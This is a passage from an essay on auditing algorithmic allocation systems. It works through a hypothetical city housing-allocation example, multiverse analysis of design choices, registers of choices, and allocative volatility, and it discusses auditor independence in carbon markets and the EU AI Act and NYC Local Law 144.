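| Femi | 5 | 5 | No | 5 | 4 |
| Gus | 7 | 4 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Hana | 4 | 7 | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| Ivan | 5 | 4 | No | 2 | 0 |
| Jo | 2 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 0 |

Amir and Beth get flats in every run. The other two flats go to different people depending on the choices:

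| Measure of need | Points for children | Points for waiting | Who gets the other two flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | No | No | Carl, Gus |
| Visits | Yes | No | Carl, Eve |
| Visits | No | Yes | Carl, Femi |
| Visits | Yes | Yes | Eve, Femi |
| Illness | No | No | Dina, Hana |
| Illness | Yes | No | Dina, Hana |
| Illness | No | Yes | Dina, Femi |
| Illness | Yes | Yes | Femi, Hana |

The auditor can tell the city that none of the three disputes affects Amir and Beth. Their flats still depend on accurate records and on choices that nobody has disputed.

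Ivan and Jo get nothing in any run, but the auditor should say only that no combination of these options selects them. Suppose Jo is seriously ill but avoids doctors and hospitals. Both measures of need depend on contact with the health service, so both miss Jo. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) similarly warns that equally accurate models may all treat the same qualified people as bad risks. An auditor should therefore look at the people no run selects and ask what the options have in common.

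The other six are competing for two flats, and their results depend on what the city chose. Each of them should get a reason for that choice as well as an explanation of their score. Reviewing earlier work, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that a decision is hard to justify on its merits when it depends on which of several equally defensible models an organisation uses. It adds that researchers have rarely tested whether such differences survive when people make the final decision. An auditor should therefore compare the runs with the decisions that caseworkers actually made.

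If the city has no good reason for its choices, it could draw lots among the six, giving each a one-in-three chance. *Allocation Multiplicity* points out that organisations usually take the top scorers and overlook methods that use chance.

The last column of the first table shows how many of the combinations the auditor tried would select each person, not a probability. Four of the eight combinations would select Femi, but that does not mean Femi has a 50% chance of deserving a flat.

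An auditor who runs every combination of choices also finds results that changing one choice at a time would miss. Suppose the city starts from the illness score with no extra points, and the auditor changes each choice separately. Carl, Dina, Femi, Gus and Hana each get a flat in at least one of the four runs, but Eve never does, because she gets one only if the city both counts visits and gives points for children. Lo Piano and colleagues criticize most economic evaluations of nutrition policy for varying one factor at a time, which can overlook combinations like this.

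### Who decides what is defensible?

The auditor's list of options is itself a value judgment and can heavily affect the results. Femi gets a flat in all four runs that count waiting time and in none of the four that don't. An auditor who thinks every reasonable system counts waiting time would group Femi with Amir and Beth, while one who thinks no reasonable system does would group Femi with Ivan and Jo.

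This objection is correct, but it applies even more strongly to an audit that tests only the city's own choice, since that is a list of one option. The auditor can also publish the list, invite applicants and critics to add to it, and give a reason for every option left out. The finding is then conditional, as Betz recommends for experts, and states that given these options, these people win in every run. The earlier question of who should set an account's conventions also applies to the list.

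Mixing options that measure different things can also mislead. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which reanalyses a study by Birkenmaier and Lechner, keeps two kinds of regression apart for this reason. The city's auditor could likewise separate the visits runs from the illness runs. If the flats are meant to relieve emergency rooms, only the first four runs are relevant, and Carl gets a flat in three of them. If they are meant for the sickest people, only the illness runs are relevant, and he gets a flat in none of them. Stating the purpose shortens the list of runs to consider, but somebody has to choose that purpose.

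A more practical objection is that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of choices. Ten choices with two options each require 1,024 runs, and twenty require more than a million. That many runs may be feasible for a small model that trains in seconds, but not for one that takes a week. *One Model Many Scores* (2023), which applies multiverse analysis to the fairness of automated decisions, suggests that analysts can run a sample of the combinations when they can't run them all.

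Sampling works well for finding out which choices matter but less well for protecting individuals. Gus gets a flat in one of the eight runs, so an auditor who picks four at random will miss that run half the time. If Gus complains, the auditor can search for a run that selects Gus instead of relying on the sample.

Another way to cut the number of runs is to drop the choices that have little effect, but it would be risky to guess in advance which ones those are. *One Model Many Scores* found that measured fairness depended strongly on how past cases were divided between training and testing to give both parts a similar mix, a step many engineers would consider routine. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) reviews methods for working out from the runs themselves which choices matter, such as counting how often changing a single choice changes the outcome, or measuring how far the result moves.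 In the city, changing either the measure of need or the rule on waiting always changes who gets a flat, but changing the measure of need moves 1.5 flats on average, compared with one for waiting and 0.75 for children. The two methods rank the choices differently, so the auditor should report both.

### A register of choices

A developer who has seen all eight runs can also pick the one that gives the result they want. A manager who wants Carl to get a flat could adopt "visits, no points for waiting" and justify it afterwards. *One Model Many Scores* calls a version of this "fairness hacking", which is possible because one model can get many different fairness scores depending on how someone tests it. The paper recommends reporting all of the results.

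The city could also write down its choices and reasons before it sees which applicants they favour, testing the system on past cases if necessary. It would need a register, which might look like this:

| Choice | Adopted | Rejected | Who decided | Reason given | Flats that change hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of need | Emergency visits | Illness score | Project team | The data were easier to get | 1.5 |
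| Children | Three extra points | No extra points | City council | Homelessness does children lasting harm | 0.75 |
| Waiting | One point a year | No points | Housing staff | Past practice | 1 |

The last column gives the average number of flats that go to somebody else when the city changes only that choice. Unlike the code, this invented register shows that the choice with the largest effect has the weakest reason behind it and that the council never voted on it.

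The register should also keep old entries. Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a choice after seeing the results, as the makers of the hospital software did when they planned to replace cost as a target. Dated entries let an auditor distinguish a justified change from a convenient one. Lo Piano and colleagues describe an older scheme, NUSAP, that gives every figure in a policy debate a "pedigree", a judgment of the quality of the process behind it. The register's columns for who decided and why serve much the same purpose.

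A register is reliable only if someone checks it. Amsterdam's register still included a favourable claim about Smart Check after the pilot had given good reason to doubt it. New York City's annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools had a record number of entries in 2026. But according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools. An auditor could pick a few agencies at random, look at the software they pay for, and see how much of it is on the list.

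### What if there are fewer places next year?

The eight runs assume four flats, but a change in budget could change that number. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) want auditors to test for *allocative volatility*, which is how much groups' relative chances of selection change with the number of places and the accuracy of the score.

Their model has two groups whose risks follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average higher by a gap Δ. The score mixes each person's true risk with random noise:

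score = ρ × true risk + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

The score ranks people exactly by risk when ρ is 1 and at random when ρ is 0. The disparity D is the higher-risk group's chance of selection divided by the other group's. As places become very scarce, D grows roughly in proportion to exp(*t*ρΔ), where *t* is the cut-off score. Scarcity raises *t* and accuracy raises ρ, so each increases the other's effect on D.

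For two groups of equal size and a gap of half a standard deviation, the same model gives these ratios:

| Share of people who get a place | D when ρ = 0.5 | D when ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Doubling ρ has a modest effect when there are places for half the people, but when there are places for only 1%, the higher-risk group goes from being twice as likely to be selected to almost four times as likely.

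Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in records of 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency and in American breast cancer data. In the cancer data, if there were places for 5% of patients, the model would select 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of White patients. They tested the effect of accuracy by adding noise to the models' scores, so the experiment shows what happens when scores become less accurate and only suggests what would happen if they became more accurate.

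Moon and colleagues conclude that removing bias from the data won't remove the disparity, and that noise had been protecting some groups from near-total exclusion. The mathematics is sound, but a large ratio, such as strict ranking can produce, isn't necessarily unfair. In the cancer data, Black patients had a higher average predicted risk of dying within five years (42% against 33%), so an accurate score should select them more often if the places are for the patients in most danger. Moon and colleagues accept that accuracy can harm or help a group depending on what is being allocated, and that whether to trade accuracy for a smaller disparity is a policy question. One option they suggest is to put everyone above a threshold in a single band and draw lots within it.

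An outcome audit based on this year's budget doesn't show how a cut would affect each group, but the auditor can show councillors this by filling in a table like the one above with the city's own data.

### Testing for gaming before launch

According to the city's register, each emergency visit earns a point. Under the adopted rules, Eve and Femi each have 10 points and Carl has 9. If Carl makes two more visits, Carl will have 11 points and either Eve or Femi will lose a flat, even though Carl is no needier than before. The extra visits also make the emergency room busier.

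The city could have found this out before launch by asking who can change each input, how hard that would be, and whether the change would serve the purpose of the flats. Applicants can't add to their years of waiting by trying harder, and staff can check whether they have children, but almost anyone can make another hospital visit. The city could then have given a few caseworkers and former applicants the published rules and paid them to raise an invented applicant's score as easily as they could.

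The same exercise would have shown that HFC-23 credits could make a factory's waste worth more than its product. Goodhart's law is a good reason to expect such opportunities, but an auditor can't tell from it where they are.

Testers won't think of everything, so the auditor should also look for suspicious patterns afterwards. One sign of gaming is a cluster of figures just on the favourable side of a threshold. In California, for example, nearly all the forest owners' forecasts came within 5% of the lowest figure the rules allowed.

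### What auditors need to see

A code auditor needs the software, its documentation and some test cases. An outcome auditor needs individual records that include the system's decisions and each person's group. A conventions auditor needs to know which options the designers rejected and be able to rerun the system with different choices. This usually requires the training data, because changing a target variable means training a new model.

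In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how limited access to data affects audits. They simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage. The auditor had about the simplest task possible, estimating whether the model treated groups differently. They compared three levels of access: totals only, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. Cutting down or anonymising the individual records to protect privacy could greatly increase errors in the estimates, so an auditor might clear a biased system or condemn a fair one.

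Small samples cause the same problem. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of blameless people in every group, and the auditor receives records for only 30 blameless people from a minority group. About one time in four, the measured rate for that group will be 10% or lower, or 30% or higher, even though its true rate is the same as every other group's.

Totals for each group are safer to share than individual records, because one person's record hardly changes them, and an organisation can add a little random noise to protect privacy further. But an auditor who has only the totals the organisation chose to calculate can't work out what would have happened under another convention. Where the law forbids sharing records, the organisation can run the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for the journalists, although the auditor then has to trust that it ran them properly.

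Privacy law can also stop an organisation from checking its own system for bias, because the check may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. An exception in EU law already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this exception, where strictly necessary, to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. It gives the example of a biased tool for scoring applications for public permits.

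### Who pays the auditor?

In the voluntary carbon market, project developers choose and pay the firms that check their credits. Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* that this makes an unbiased check impossible. They looked at 95 projects that Verra had certified and that Verra or other researchers later found to have serious over-claiming problems. According to the climate news outlet Drilled, 21 of the 33 auditing firms Verra had approved had worked on at least one of these projects, in 305 audits altogether.

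*The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, gives two reasons why auditors may side with their clients. An auditor who rejects most of a client's credits is unlikely to be hired again. People also drift towards their client's view without noticing, and in experiments this happens even when the client is imaginary. In one experiment, making auditors explain their reasoning to a panel made the bias worse.

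Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* responds that Giles and Coglianese picked 95 bad projects out of 2,485, that just four firms validated most of the troubled ones, and that clients pay for audits in nearly every industry. Verra says oversight is what matters, and it has suspended four firms that audited rice projects. Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reports that the auditors' trade body also rejected the study.

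Verra is right that such a sample can't show how often auditors fail, as Coglianese also says. The sample was meant to test whether the failures came from one or two bad firms. They did not, though four firms account for most of them. But without a comparison group, the study can't show that the way auditors are paid caused the failures.

Verra also says that an auditor's job is to determine whether a project has followed the rules, which is close to a code audit. Much of the over-crediting came from baselines the rules allowed, so an honest, independent auditor doing that job could have approved many of the same credits. Giles and Coglianese complain that registries nevertheless tell buyers that audits guarantee real savings.

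*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to have their pollution audited. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that 233 of the plants moved to a new system, while the rest, the comparison group, went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

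Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees per audit, according to UChicago Urban Labs. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, and accurate auditors earned a bonus in the second year.

Auditors had routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because all the changes were made together, the trial can't show which mattered most. Verra could credit the rechecks, since they are a form of oversight, while Giles and Coglianese could credit the payments. A regulator designing audits for AI might as well adopt all the changes.

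The package suits some AI audits better than others. A second auditor can recompute a model's error rates, just as a second engineer can measure a chimney again, but nobody can recheck whether a list of defensible options is right. A regulator could instead pay two auditors to draw up their lists separately. If an option appeared on only one list, the other auditor would have to explain why they left it out.

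### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most extensive rules, but those relevant here are not yet in force. The Act classifies certain uses as high-risk, including CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring (European Commission, *AI Act*). The duties that will apply to these uses include risk management, data governance and human oversight (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

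Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. The regulation that widened the bias exception, which EU legislators signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national supervision were running late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duty.

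The Act as adopted in 2024 comes close to requiring a register of choices. Developers of high-risk systems must document their key design choices, the reasons for them, and what the system is meant to optimise. But they don't have to publish this documentation, and most developers of stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance.

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers who use automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. These outcome audits compare the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes and races, but don't examine why the employer chose one target variable over another.

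Few employers complied at first. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and that some employers said their tools did neither. Many also had no record of applicants' race or sex. The city relied on complaints and had received none, perhaps because a candidate can't easily tell an employer that broke the law from one whose tool is exempt.

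In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the state's auditors found 17 possible violations. The city promised improvements.

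The law firm WilmerHale's November warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), predicts more aggressive enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department, which has gained money and staff under Commissioner Sam Levine. But the department also enforces many other laws, so it will have to divide its attention between them and the hiring law.
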